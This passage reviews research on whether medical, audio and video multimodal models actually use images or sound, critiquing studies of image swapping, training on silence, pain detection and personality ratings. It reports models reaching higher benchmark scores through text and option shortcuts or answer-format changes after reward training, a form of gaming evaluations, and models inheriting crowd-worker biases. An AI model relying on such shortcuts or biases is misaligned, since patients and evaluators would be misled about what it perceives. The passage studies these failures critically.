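| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% |

Scores on open questions also fell, by 3.7 to 8.6 points, probably because cropping removes context. A close-up of a kidney, for example, may not show which side of the body it is on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller field of view or the unfamiliar look of a cropped image could also explain the drop. Cropping to a region of the same size elsewhere in the image would help distinguish between these explanations.

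If the answer also depends on context outside the organ, a box around the organ marks what the question is about but leaves out some of the evidence, so locating the organ and answering the question are separate skills.

Boxes can also be systematically wrong. When a request named a side, as in "Left Kidney", GPT-5.1 put 75% of its boxes on the wrong side, while GPT-5.5 put none there. A rate so far above the 50% expected from guessing suggests that GPT-5.1 often took "left" to mean the viewer's left. Scans usually show the patient's left on the viewer's right.

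### Removing the image

The wording of medical questions often contains strong clues to the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks, including VQA-RAD, without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers also fine-tuned a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to answer such questions from patterns in the text alone, although a model that also receives the images won't necessarily learn to do so.

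Researchers don't always run this test on the models they fine-tune. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports it for several models as released, including Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored 53.9% with images and 36.5% without. The paper leaves out its own fine-tuned models because fine-tuning might change how much a model relies on the image, or strengthen its preference for certain answer positions. A stronger position preference would complicate the result, but a change in reliance on the image is what the test is meant to detect.

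### Swapping the image after reward-based training

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers. One was trained on text-only medical questions and the other on PMC-VQA. ChatGPT wrote PMC-VQA's questions and answers from figure captions in medical papers, so the labels did not come directly from experts.

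Each model answered 100 questions from each of four datasets: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PMC-VQA and PathVQA, which uses pathology images. It answered every question with the right image, with a grey rectangle, and with a random image from the same dataset. Image sensitivity, the share of answers that changed when the image was swapped, was 48.2% for the original model and 39.8% for the one trained on PMC-VQA, while accuracy with the right image rose from 56.5% to 58.8%. The model trained on text alone had a sensitivity of 50.0%.

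Zafar and colleagues conclude that the remaining 60% of answers "ignore image content entirely". That does not follow, because the swapped image may have the same correct answer. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" for half the images, a model that read every image perfectly would keep its answer about half the time. Tang, Ning and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *SIVA-RL* that an outcome may stay the same after an image is altered because the alteration was irrelevant, because other evidence in the image was sufficient, or because the model relied on the text.

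The differences in sensitivity between models are more informative than the level, since all three were tested on the same questions. Treating their results as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 1.5 to 15 points for the 8.4-point fall in sensitivity, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The grey rectangle, however, reduced accuracy by almost the same amount in both models, 13.0 points in the original and 12.5 in the one trained on PMC-VQA.

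The individual datasets are too small to support firm conclusions. On PathVQA, the text-trained model scored 56% with the right images and 65% with the wrong ones. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a plain-language account of the study, presents the actual image as having become a distraction for the model. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the right image to 5 points better.

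On VQA-RAD, the model trained on PMC-VQA changed its answer less often than the original model (29% against 43%), but its accuracy improved more when it had the right image instead of a swapped one (17 points against 9). Zafar and colleagues attribute the wider gap to better text patterns, but a pattern in the text alone would help equally with either image.

They also examined the models' written reasoning. The model trained on PMC-VQA described something in the image in 70% of its responses, and in 61% of those its answer stayed the same after the swap, compared with 54.5% for the original model. They call these cases hallucinated visual reasoning, though some of the descriptions may be true and relevant for the same reason that an unchanged answer may be right. It is harder to defend the text-trained model's response when asked whether the liver was normal in what was now a chest X-ray.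 The response stated that such an image does not show the liver in detail, then described a liver of normal size and shape. The response from the model trained on PMC-VQA was that it could not tell.

### Reconciling the two evaluations

A later paper's results seem at first to conflict with these findings. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same three models on 400 questions from the same four datasets. Neither reward-trained model showed a statistically significant improvement over the original in accuracy or in the paper's main grounding measure, the share of questions a model gets wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one.

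The two papers are compatible, because finding no significant gain does not rule out a loss. The later paper does not test whether the fall in sensitivity was significant. But it weakens the earlier paper's claim that accuracy improved, since the 2.3-point rise could be due to chance.

The later paper evidently reports the same results as the earlier one, so it is also not an independent replication. For all three models, the average accuracies with real, grey and shuffled images match, and so do the shares of changed answers. However, the papers define "shuffled" differently. The earlier paper describes a random image from the same dataset, while the later one describes the original image cut into small patches and rearranged. Rearranged patches keep the colours and textures of the original, so if the later description is correct, an unchanged answer is even weaker evidence that a model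 ignored the image.

The later paper also tests the models with no image at all. Without the image, the original model's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 34.5%, while the accuracy of the model trained on PMC-VQA fell only from 58.8% to 54.8%. Reward-based training therefore raised accuracy by about 20 points without the image and by about 2 points with it. This looks much like the result for video, but when a grey rectangle replaced the image, training raised accuracy by only 2.8 points.

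Some of the 20 points may reflect a greater willingness to answer, not newly learned text shortcuts. The original model may often have declined to answer when it received no image, while rewards for correct answers may have taught the fine-tuned model always to guess. The wording of the request can also matter. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess without an image than when asked as if the image were there.

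### Rewarding answers that change with the image

The later paper's main purpose was to test a remedy, a model called CORAL. Zafar and colleagues started again from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used GRPO with LoRA, but added a term to the reward:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer changes when a hard negative replaces the image.

A hard negative is an image that looks similar but has a different recorded answer. These were found with CLIP, a model that converts images into vectors so that similar images get similar vectors. A correct answer earns 1.5 if it changes with the image and 1 if it does not. A wrong answer earns 0.5 if it changes and 0 if it does not. The reward therefore favours correct answers that depend on the image over correct answers that do not.

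CORAL reached an accuracy of 63.3%, a gain of 6.7 points with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 12.5. The share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. Yet it changed its answer after shuffling less often than any other model, though the extra reward was meant to have roughly the opposite effect. Zafar and colleagues report this as an unfavourable result.

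Separating the changed answers by type makes this less puzzling. The figures in the table are percentages of all 400 questions, and some were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Model | All changed answers | Right with real image, wrong with shuffled | Wrong with real image, right with shuffled | Wrong both times, but differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2 | 26.8 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
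| Rewards, text only | 50.0 | 27.0 | 16.5 | 6.5 |
| Rewards, PMC-VQA | 39.8 | 23.2 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| CORAL | 30.2 | 22.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

About half of the fall in sensitivity after training on PMC-VQA came from fewer switches between one wrong answer and another, which suggests steadier answers more than less use of the image. CORAL changed its answers least often, but in three quarters of those changes its answer with the real image had been correct, compared with 55% for the original model. CORAL also answers directly, while the other models reason at length first, and long reasoning gives a small disturbance more chances to change the answer. Image sensitivity therefore reflects both use of the image and instability, so a lower figure is not always worse.

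It is unclear how much of CORAL's gain comes from the hard negatives, because none of the comparison models had the same training without the extra term. CORAL's training images came from PMC-VQA, PathVQA and SLAKE, which are also three of the four test datasets. On the fourth, VQA-RAD, accuracy rose by 6 points, but the interval for that gain includes zero.

A hard negative may also leave the correct answer to the original question unchanged, because its different recorded answer may belong to a different question. The similarity scores run up to 1.00, which suggests that some pairs are the same image or near copies. For such a pair, the extra reward would encourage the model to change its answer even though the image has barely changed, if at all.

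Xi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MedLVR*, used annotated regions differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1.2 million questions with answers and boxes. For images other than chest X-rays, the boxes came from expert annotations, but a language model wrote the accompanying questions. Before answering, the model takes eight internal steps that produce no text, and training pushes its internal states toward the visual features of the boxed region. They then trained the model further with rewards.

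On five other medical benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 53.4%, versus 48.3% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Xi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that their method strengthens the use of visual evidence. Higher accuracy alone cannot show that, and the model does not mark a box on the image for a doctor to check.

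## Audio models: gains that survive training on silence

Most of the tests on scans removed or swapped the image only after training had finished. A stricter experiment removes the evidence during training, so the model cannot learn from it. Chen, Chen and colleagues did this in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) with audio language models, which take sound and text and answer in text. They trained two models on questions with the real recordings, then trained fresh copies with silence in place of every recording. On one benchmark, when tested with real sound, the copies trained on silence improved more than half as much as those trained on the recordings.

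### Four training methods, with and without sound

The two models were Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and the older Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. The training set had 10,446 multiple-choice questions about short recordings of everyday sounds, instruments and conversations, drawn from a collection that *Audio-Cogito* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Another Qwen model wrote the questions and answers. Experts only refined about 500 sample questions for it to imitate, so the answers are not expert labels.

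Chen and colleagues compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was label-only.
- In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the original model answered each question eight times and then trained on whichever of its answers were correct.
- GRPO rewarded correct final answers.
- VCRL, a variant of GRPO, favoured questions on which the model's attempts were split between right and wrong.

All four used LoRA for 200 steps, with three random seeds.

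They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks. Domain experts wrote the questions and answers for *MMAU* (2024), which covers speech, music and other sounds. MMAR also includes mixtures of these and is designed to require more reasoning. The table shows gains on MMAU, in percentage points, over the original model under the same test condition. With sound, the original Omni-3B scored 63.1% and the original Qwen2-Audio scored 45.2%.

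| Model and method | Trained and tested with sound | Trained with sound, tested on silence | Trained on silence, tested with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-3B, SFT | +6.7 | +6.6 | +3.8 |
| Omni-3B, RFT | +2.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Omni-3B, GRPO | +8.0 | +6.7 | +4.0 |
| Omni-3B, VCRL | +8.0 | +6.6 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio, SFT | +10.7 | +8.4 | +7.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio, RFT | +3.0 | +2.3 | +5.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio, GRPO | +14.8 | +11.2 | +7.6 |
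| Qwen2-Audio, VCRL | +12.4 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

The three columns average 8.2, 6.9 and 4.8 points. The corresponding averages on MMAR are 3.7, 2.2 and 1.1, so the gains there are smaller and depend more on sound.

### What a model can learn from silence

The silence differed between questions only in length, so it could not help a model predict the correct option. Training on it does not reward a model for distinguishing sounds, such as a flute from a violin. Any improvement must come from how the model handles the question, the options or its own answer.

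That rules out better audio perception, but it doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut. It may have learned to answer in the required form. Before training, 17.2% of Qwen2-Audio's answers on MMAU matched none of the options, and after GRPO only 7.6% did. If the model was as accurate on the questions it newly answered with a listed option as on those it had already answered that way, the change in format alone would explain about 5 of the 14.8 points.

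The true share may be larger. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested the untrained Qwen2-Audio on MMAU, but used a language model to interpret answers that simple matching could not. The model scored 63.9% with sound and 38.3% without. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it scored 45.2% with sound and about 29% with silence before training, and 60.0% and about 40% after GRPO. Training therefore raised its scores to roughly what the untrained model got under more lenient scoring. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the benchmark versions may have too, but it suggests that much of this model's gain came from giving answers in a form the scoring program accepts.

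An earlier experiment also suggests that some of the gain does not come from cues in audio questions. In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2-Audio on written science questions without sound. The model's MMAU score when tested with sound rose from 52.7% to 60.2%, compared with 63.2% after training on human-written questions with their recordings. Science questions cannot teach a model which answers are common in questions about sound. Rouditchenko and colleagues attribute the gain to better reasoning about text.

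### Withholding the answer options

Chen and colleagues then removed the options from the test questions and had a language model judge whether each free-form answer meant the same as the reference answer. Both original models scored about 27%, and most of the gains from training disappeared. For Qwen2-Audio with GRPO, the gain on MMAU fell from 14.8 points to 2.3. When the options were also removed from the training questions, the gain was 2.0 points, so the difference in format between training and test does not explain the fall.

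They conclude that the models had learned to exploit cues in the questions and options. In their example, an MMAU recording of someone whistling a tune, the options are four nursery rhymes. The original Qwen2-Audio chose the wrong one, while the GRPO version correctly chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb". But the GRPO version made the same choice when given silence instead of the recording, and without the options it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

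The overall collapse is harder to interpret, because naming a sound unaided is a different skill from choosing among four descriptions of it. A model that has become better at telling a clarinet from an oboe might still answer "a woodwind instrument", which the judge, following its instructions, would mark wrong. The small gains that remained also depended on sound, averaging 1.4 points with sound and 0.1 with silence across the eight combinations.

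Results for individual questions are more favourable to the training than the averages suggest. Chen and colleagues retested questions that GRPO had corrected for Qwen2-Audio on MMAU, leaving out any that the original model got right in the retests. Of the remaining 122, the trained model still answered 53 correctly with silence and missed 69. It also missed 62 of those 69 when it had sound but no options, and Chen and colleagues count these as cases where sound was only a secondary cue for choosing among the options. But the benchmark's task is to choose among options by listening. Some of these 69 corrections were probably lucky guesses. Even so, the count shows that the gains under silence and with sound can fall on different questions, so a gain of 11.2 points under silence does not mean that text explains 11.2 of the 14.8 points gained with sound.

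The experiment covers two fairly small models, one training set and two multiple-choice benchmarks. Results might differ for larger models, longer training, or tasks such as transcription, where the question reveals little about the answer. Chen and colleagues also ran the silent test on six models that other groups had trained, with mixed results. R1-AQA gained 23.4 points on MMAU with sound and 17.2 with silence. But two of the three models built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gained over 4 points with sound and only about 1.5 with silence.

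### Selecting questions by how much the sound contributes

Researchers already knew that models could answer many of these questions without listening. Foo and colleagues give the example of a question asking what made the "moo" sound. In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025), He, Du and colleagues gave five models the MMAU questions with silent audio, and the models averaged 49.8%, against 25.5% for random guessing. Foo and colleagues warn that silence can itself disturb a model's answers, so they left the audio out altogether. This made little difference for the two models in both studies, whose MMAU scores differed by half a point at most.

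He and colleagues define the audio contribution of a question, for a given model, as

audio contribution = (1 if right with sound, else 0) − (1 if right with silence, else 0).

A value of 1 means the model was right only with the sound, 0 means the sound made no difference to whether it was right, and −1 means it was right only with silence. To sort their training set, AudioMCQ, they used only the results with silence. The set has 571,118 questions, which a language model wrote mostly from captions. Three models answered each question with 30 seconds of silence in place of the audio. If at least two were right, the question counted as "weak", and otherwise as "strong". About 55% were weak. The rule does not require any model to be right with sound, so a question with a wrong label can also count as strong.

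They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, using different questions in each stage. A third benchmark, MMSU, covers spoken language.

| Questions for fine-tuning, then GRPO | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.5% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Mixed, then mixed | 74.2% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Weak, then strong | 78.2% | 65.3% | 69.3% |
| Mixed, then strong | 76.4% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
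| GRPO only, all questions | 78.1% | 63.0% | 70.2% |

Using strong questions for GRPO helped on all three benchmarks. But the best MMAU score came from fine-tuning on questions that models could answer without sound, which He and colleagues attribute to about half of MMAU also being answerable without sound. That score was only 0.1 points higher than the one from GRPO on all the questions. They chose when to stop training by testing on the same MMAU questions with the options reordered, so the MMAU scores are probably somewhat inflated.

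The selection did not prevent gains under silence. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the model trained on mixed and then strong questions gained 5.0 points on MMAU with sound and 6.4 with silence. Like the blind filter for video questions, the selection cannot catch shortcuts a model has not yet learned. Because the mixed first stage also included many weak questions, the result does not show what training on strong questions alone would do.

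*Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors* (Nam, 2026) came closer to testing that. Nam kept only the 4,738 of 19,480 questions that the original model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, got right with the correct recording but wrong both without a recording and with an unrelated one. He added 237 examples with no audio, where the target response was that the answer could not be determined. Accuracy on a test set filtered to require listening rose from 65.9% to 67.3%, with 130 errors fixed and 108 new ones made, a difference that chance could easily produce. Part of the rise came from a program that recovered answers given in the wrong format. Without that program, two repeat runs with other random seeds scored below the original model.

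Results from a competition whose questions were filtered in a similar way, and then checked by people, also suggest that fine-tuning adds little once most text clues are gone. *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 36 entries, which combined a fine-tuned model with a larger one, scored 58.3% on 3,000 questions, where guessing would score about 25%. An entry that used the same smaller model without fine-tuning, and took a vote over different orderings of the options, scored 57.0%. Every entry missed the same 233 questions.

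### Pain in the words and pain in the voice

A model can also respond to the right sound and still misjudge it. In *TRACE* (2026), Morais, Kim and colleagues silenced short stretches of artificial sound scenes to find which moments affected a model's answer. Existing models often gave extra weight to the relevant sound but still answered wrongly.

This matters more when the sound is someone's voice and the model must judge whether they are in pain. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, Li, Dong and Vesal (2026) tested seven existing models on this task, including versions of Gemini and GPT. They did not fine-tune the models on pain labels, so the results show what the models could already do rather than the effects of label-only fine-tuning.

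The recordings are of 51 adults speaking during sessions in which they held a hand in near-freezing water or, as a control, in warm water. They rated their own pain from 1 to 10, and these ratings served as the labels, with 4 and above counted as pain. In some recordings they read neutral sentences, so only the voice could reveal pain, and in others they said their rating aloud.

Li and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on clips with pain and its accuracy on clips without pain. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

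| Task | Balanced accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | 48.1–50.2% |
| Two neutral clips of one speaker, choose the one with more pain | 40.9–52.4% |
| Neutral sentences, after 20 labelled clips of the same speaker | 47.6–54.0% |
| Spoken ratings | 89.1–99.7% |

The models that accept text alone scored about 99% when given only a transcript of the spoken ratings, so the words were enough. On neutral sentences, most models answered "no pain" almost every time. GPT-realtime made the opposite error, reporting pain in 85% of the no-pain clips.

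The neutral recordings contain some information about pain. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal signals of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A probe on an early layer of the model's audio encoder reached 74.1% on speakers it had not trained on. Probes on later layers did worse on the neutral recordings but became nearly perfect on the spoken ratings. The encoder seems to keep the words but gradually lose some of what the voice conveys.

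Loss of information is only part of the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro could nearly always tell which of two altered clips was louder or higher in pitch, yet it scored 50.0% on pain in neutral sentences. When Li and colleagues added measurements of such features to the prompt as text, its score on pairs of clips rose from 52.4% to 82.2%. With the measurements but no audio, it reached 89.4%. The model could reason from a written description of the voice but did not do so from the audio. These results do not show that the method can detect pain in general, because the researchers chose features that correlated with pain in this dataset, and the measurements did not help with single recordings.

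Brief pain from cold water may also sound different from chronic pain or pain after surgery. Li and colleagues advise against using current models to assess pain, and warn that an automated system could dismiss patients whose pain is not clearly audible. Fine-tuning on labels might not fix this. If patients in the training recordings usually said how much pain they were in, a model could reach a low loss from their words alone and learn little from the voices of patients who play down their pain or cannot describe it.

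## Personality ratings from video: correct scores without the supporting cues

The speakers in the pain recordings rated their own pain, but personality labels for video usually come from strangers' impressions. A model can often match those impressions while failing questions about what the person in the video did. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this with MM-OCEAN, a benchmark of 1,104 short clips and 5,320 questions about cues in them. They tested 27 multimodal models in May 2026. On average, a model failed the cue questions on 51% of the clips it had rated correctly.

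Kang and colleagues call this prejudice, a term that suggests the models rely on stereotypes, but the benchmark doesn't test for stereotypes directly. They also didn't fine-tune any model on the personality scores, so their results describe the models as released and don't show the effects of label-only fine-tuning.

### Where the scores come from

The clips come from First Impressions, a dataset of 10,000 clips of people talking to a camera, each about 15 seconds long. It has scores for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Crowd workers saw two clips at a time and chose, for instance, which person looked friendlier or more organised. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) reports that the dataset has about 345,000 such pairs, each judged by only one worker.

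The dataset's makers turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry–Luce model. For each trait it gives every clip a number s, chosen so that the formula

probability of choosing A over B = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

fits the workers' choices as well as possible. If A's number is 1 higher than B's, for example, workers should choose A 73% of the time. Kang and colleagues divided the resulting scores into five levels, from "very low" to "very high".

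A rating in MM-OCEAN is "correct" if it matches the crowd's impression of the person in the clip. No psychologist assessed these people, and the scores don't come from personality questionnaires. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) points out that the same person can even have different scores in different clips.

Those impressions were biased. Jacques Junior and colleagues found that workers favoured women over men overall, especially for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and judged older men conscientious more often than younger men. The gender differences were larger in the scores than in the original choices, probably because combining many comparisons averages out random choices but keeps shared preferences. *First Impressions* (2018), a survey, describes an earlier analysis of the same labels that found a bias in favour of white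 people and against African Americans.

A model that used a person's sex or race could therefore match the scores better than one that ignored them. This resembles the surgical ink on the skin lesions, but it is harder to fix because the irrelevant cue probably influenced the workers' judgment itself, whereas the ink marked a judgment that doctors had made on other grounds. Label-only fine-tuning on these scores would reward a model for learning the workers' biases, and the model would then appear to improve on a test set scored by the same crowd.

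### Rating, explaining and finding cues

Each model did three tasks for every clip. First, it rated the five traits on the five-level scale. Second, it listed what it had observed, with times, and gave a reason for each rating. GPT-4o-mini scored these explanations from 1 to 10, using the crowd's trait levels and a checked list of observations but not the video. Third, the model answered six-option multiple-choice questions about which trait a person's behaviour between two given times best supported, when an expression changed, or what was happening in a region of the picture given by coordinates.

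Language models drafted the observations and questions. One model listed the behaviours in each clip, and 24 trained annotators checked the lists, accepting 78% of the items unchanged. A second model was given the crowd's trait levels and explained how the behaviours supported them. A third model used the behaviours and explanations to write seven questions per clip. Kang and colleagues dropped every question that two models both answered correctly from the text alone, and expert reviewers checked the rest. An average of 4.8 questions per clip remained.

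A model passes the rating task on a clip if at least half of its ratings exactly match the crowd's levels, which means three of the five. It passes the explanation task with an average score of at least 7, and the cue task by answering at least half of the clip's questions correctly. The two main measures are

Prejudice Rate = P(fails cue task | passes rating task)

Holistic-Grounding Rate = P(passes all three tasks).

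The Prejudice Rate counts clips instead of individual ratings, and the cue questions need not concern the traits that the model rated correctly.

The 13 proprietary models were versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and the 14 open ones included models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The table shows nine of the 27 models.

| Model | Ratings correct | Cue questions correct | Prejudice Rate | Holistic-Grounding Rate |
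|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1% | 66.5% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 66.4% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3% | 70.6% | 10.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2% | 49.7% | 40.7% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 31.9% | 69.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 53.1% | 48.1% | 41.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B (open) | 55.7% | 57.0% | 29.8% | 11.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 55.9% | 36.6% | 64.5% | 5.8% |
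| InternVL3-8B (open) | 43.8% | 26.4% | 75.6% | 0.0% |

Across the 27 models, the Holistic-Grounding Rate ranged from 0 to 33.5% and averaged 10.4%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since, and these probably do better on the cue questions. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, accuracy on cues doubled, while accuracy on ratings rose by less than three points.

The best open models were close to the best proprietary ones except at finding cues. Kang and colleagues averaged the scores of the top three models in each group on each task. The proprietary models led 59.1% to 55.8% on ratings, 6.6 to 6.4 on explanations, and 67.8% to 49.8% on cue questions. They led by about 20 percentage points on cue questions that involved locating something in time or space, and by 6 to 11 points on the others.

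The Holistic-Grounding Rate is more useful for ranking models than for estimating how many of their judgments are sound. Raising the pass mark for explanations from 7 to 8 cuts the best model's rate from 33.5% to about 4.7%. Two other judge models scored the explanations about 0.7 and 1.0 points lower on average, but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

### How much the Prejudice Rate adds to the cue score

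If a model's success at rating a clip were independent of its success on that clip's cue questions, its Prejudice Rate would equal the share of all clips on which it failed the cue task. Kang and colleagues don't report that share, but it can be estimated from the models' accuracy on individual questions.

GPT-4o answered 31.9% of the cue questions correctly. On a clip with four questions it needs two correct answers to pass. If its chance of success is the same on every question and the questions are independent, it fails with probability

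0.681⁴ + 4 × 0.319 × 0.681³ ≈ 0.62.

On a clip with five questions, the model needs three correct answers, and its probability of failing rises to 0.81. Its reported Prejudice Rate of 69.7% lies between these two figures. The same calculation gives similar results for much stronger and weaker models.

| Model | Expected with four questions | Expected with five questions | Reported Prejudice Rate |
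|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 16% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 51% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34% | 54% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 81% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 96% | 87.9% |

Of the 27 reported rates, 26 fall between the two expected values. The exception, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, did no better than chance on the cue questions, and its rate is slightly below both values.

The Prejudice Rate therefore adds little information beyond a model's score on the cue questions. A high rate shows that the model answers those questions poorly, but not that it used a stereotype to reach its ratings.

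However, this doesn't show that the models base their ratings on these cues. If a model did, it should rate clips correctly more often when it finds the cues, and its Prejudice Rate should be lower than its overall failure rate. The estimate is too rough to show whether that happens, because the number of questions varies between clips and several questions about a clip often concern the same moment, so they aren't fully independent.

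A model can also rate many people correctly without stereotyping them, by answering "medium" most of the time regardless of their behaviour or appearance. Kang and colleagues give 20% as the accuracy of random guessing, but 47.5% of the crowd's levels are "medium", so a model that always gave that answer would score 47.5%. Eight of the 27 models scored lower than that, and the average was only about 50%. InternVL3-8B answered "medium" 73% of the time.

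The cue questions also have problems. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both rated a young man low in extraversion, as the crowd had, citing his calm or low-energy manner. For a cue question, they then had to choose the trait best supported by his behaviour between 4.9 and 8.7 seconds. According to the checked observation, his gaze drifted down and to the left while he kept talking. Gemini 3 Flash chose the recorded answer, low extraversion, but GPT-4o chose high conscientiousness because of his "deliberate and careful thought process".

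Kang and colleagues present this as a correct rating without grounding, but GPT-4o may have detected the gaze and interpreted it differently. The crowd workers gave no reasons for their choices, so nobody knows whether his gaze affected their impression. The recorded answer came from models working from an analysis that already included his low score, so it is a plausible explanation of the crowd's judgment but not necessarily a faithful one. Kang and colleagues also didn't measure how well people do on these questions, which would have helped separate poor perception from debatable answers. They acknowledge that the choice of cues and wrong options may account for part of a high Prejudice Rate.

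### Changing only a person's appearance

A direct test for stereotypes would change how someone looks while keeping everything else the same. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, did this with still pictures. They generated 500 artificial faces with neutral expressions and made about 50 edited versions of each, changing one feature at a time, such as the hair, glasses, tattoos or clothing. Six open models then chose between pairs of words, such as "competent" and "incompetent", for the person in each picture. As released, without fine-tuning, each model answered 12 times per picture and pair, with different wordings and random seeds. The effect of an edit is

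shift = share of favourable choices after the edit − share before it.

About 15 features accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift in the models' judgments. Clothing style had the largest effect, while hair colour and skin irregularities had almost none. Judgments of wealth and stylishness shifted most, and judgments of personality were comparatively stable. The models also judged the unedited faces differently by group, more so by age and body type than by ethnicity or gender.

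These results show that appearance alone can change a model's conclusions about someone's character, though less than it changes conclusions about their finances. Part of the shift in the clothing result may be due to a wider view, because the edited pictures showed the whole body and the originals only the head and shoulders. A still picture of a neutral face also contains little information except appearance, so the same models might rely on appearance less in a video of someone talking. Changing a speaker's clothes but not their behaviour in the MM-OCEAN clips would test Kang and colleagues' claim about prejudice much more directly.

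### Where three experts agreed and disagreed

Expert labels may not avoid the problems of crowd impressions. In *Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts*, Shi and Choo (2025) asked three speech-language pathologists with 7 to 23 years of experience to assess children's joint attention in 25 videos of parents and children. Joint attention is sharing a focus with another person, as when a child looks from a toy to a parent and back. Each expert marked the stretches where joint attention was strong or poor, and unmarked stretches counted as moderate. Shi and Choo divided the videos into 638 five-second segments and compared the labels.

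They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the three therapists scored 0.19. The second and third therapists each labelled 51 segments "poor", but at least two of the three agreed on that label for only 10 segments. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, since two therapists who noticed the same event could have marked slightly different start and end times.

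The therapists' explanations show that they also applied different standards. In one segment, a child played with a toy plane and talked about flying to the Bahamas without looking at the parent. The second therapist, who gave most weight to eye contact, labelled this "poor". The third, who looked for signs that the child meant to communicate, labelled it "strong", and the first chose "moderate". In another segment, a child pointed at a toy lion without speaking. The second therapist counted the gaze and pointing as strong joint attention, but the third thought the gesture was mechanical.

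The three therapists agreed more about what to observe. All of them based their judgments on the child's gaze, actions and vocal sounds, and in these examples they differed mainly over how much each should count. This finding is qualitative, because Shi and Choo didn't have the therapists describe the same segments independently and measure how well the descriptions matched. The very high agreement they report, a kappa of 0.92, was between two members of their research team who were checking a model's descriptions. The study used only three experts and 25 mostly short demonstration videos, so it illustrates the difference between observation and judgment but doesn't establish how large it is.

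This difference is a serious problem for a model trained only on the final judgments. If the training set contains all three labels for the toy plane, the model minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of one third, for an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. Minimizing that loss does not train the model to recognize that the child was talking or looking away. Training on one therapist's labels would remove the contradiction, but the model would have to infer her standard from the labels. Using the majority label hides the differences in standards and leaves no label for the 23 segments on which all three therapists disagreed.

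Pooling labels could also create a new shortcut if each therapist labels only the videos from her own clinic, as often happens when expert time is expensive. Like the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals, a model could then lower its loss by recognising the room and copying that therapist's labelling habits, such as how often she uses "poor".

### Describing first and judging second

Shi and Choo built a system that separates observation from judgment, using prompts without fine-tuning. In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro watched each five-second segment and described the parent's and child's gaze, actions and vocal sounds in short factual sentences. The researchers judged 86–88% of the descriptions correct, depending on the type of cue. In the second stage, GPT-4.1 read the descriptions for a whole video and labelled each segment, both with and without examples from the other videos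 that the therapists had labelled.

The examples raised its accuracy from 45% to 64% on the 615 segments where at least two therapists agreed. Always answering "moderate" would have been right on 76.3% of them. The model was still more useful than that, because it found 64% of the segments labelled "strong". It found only about two of the 10 labelled "poor", which one therapist said are often the most important to catch. The researchers had also corrected the descriptions before the second stage, so a fully automatic version would probably do worse.

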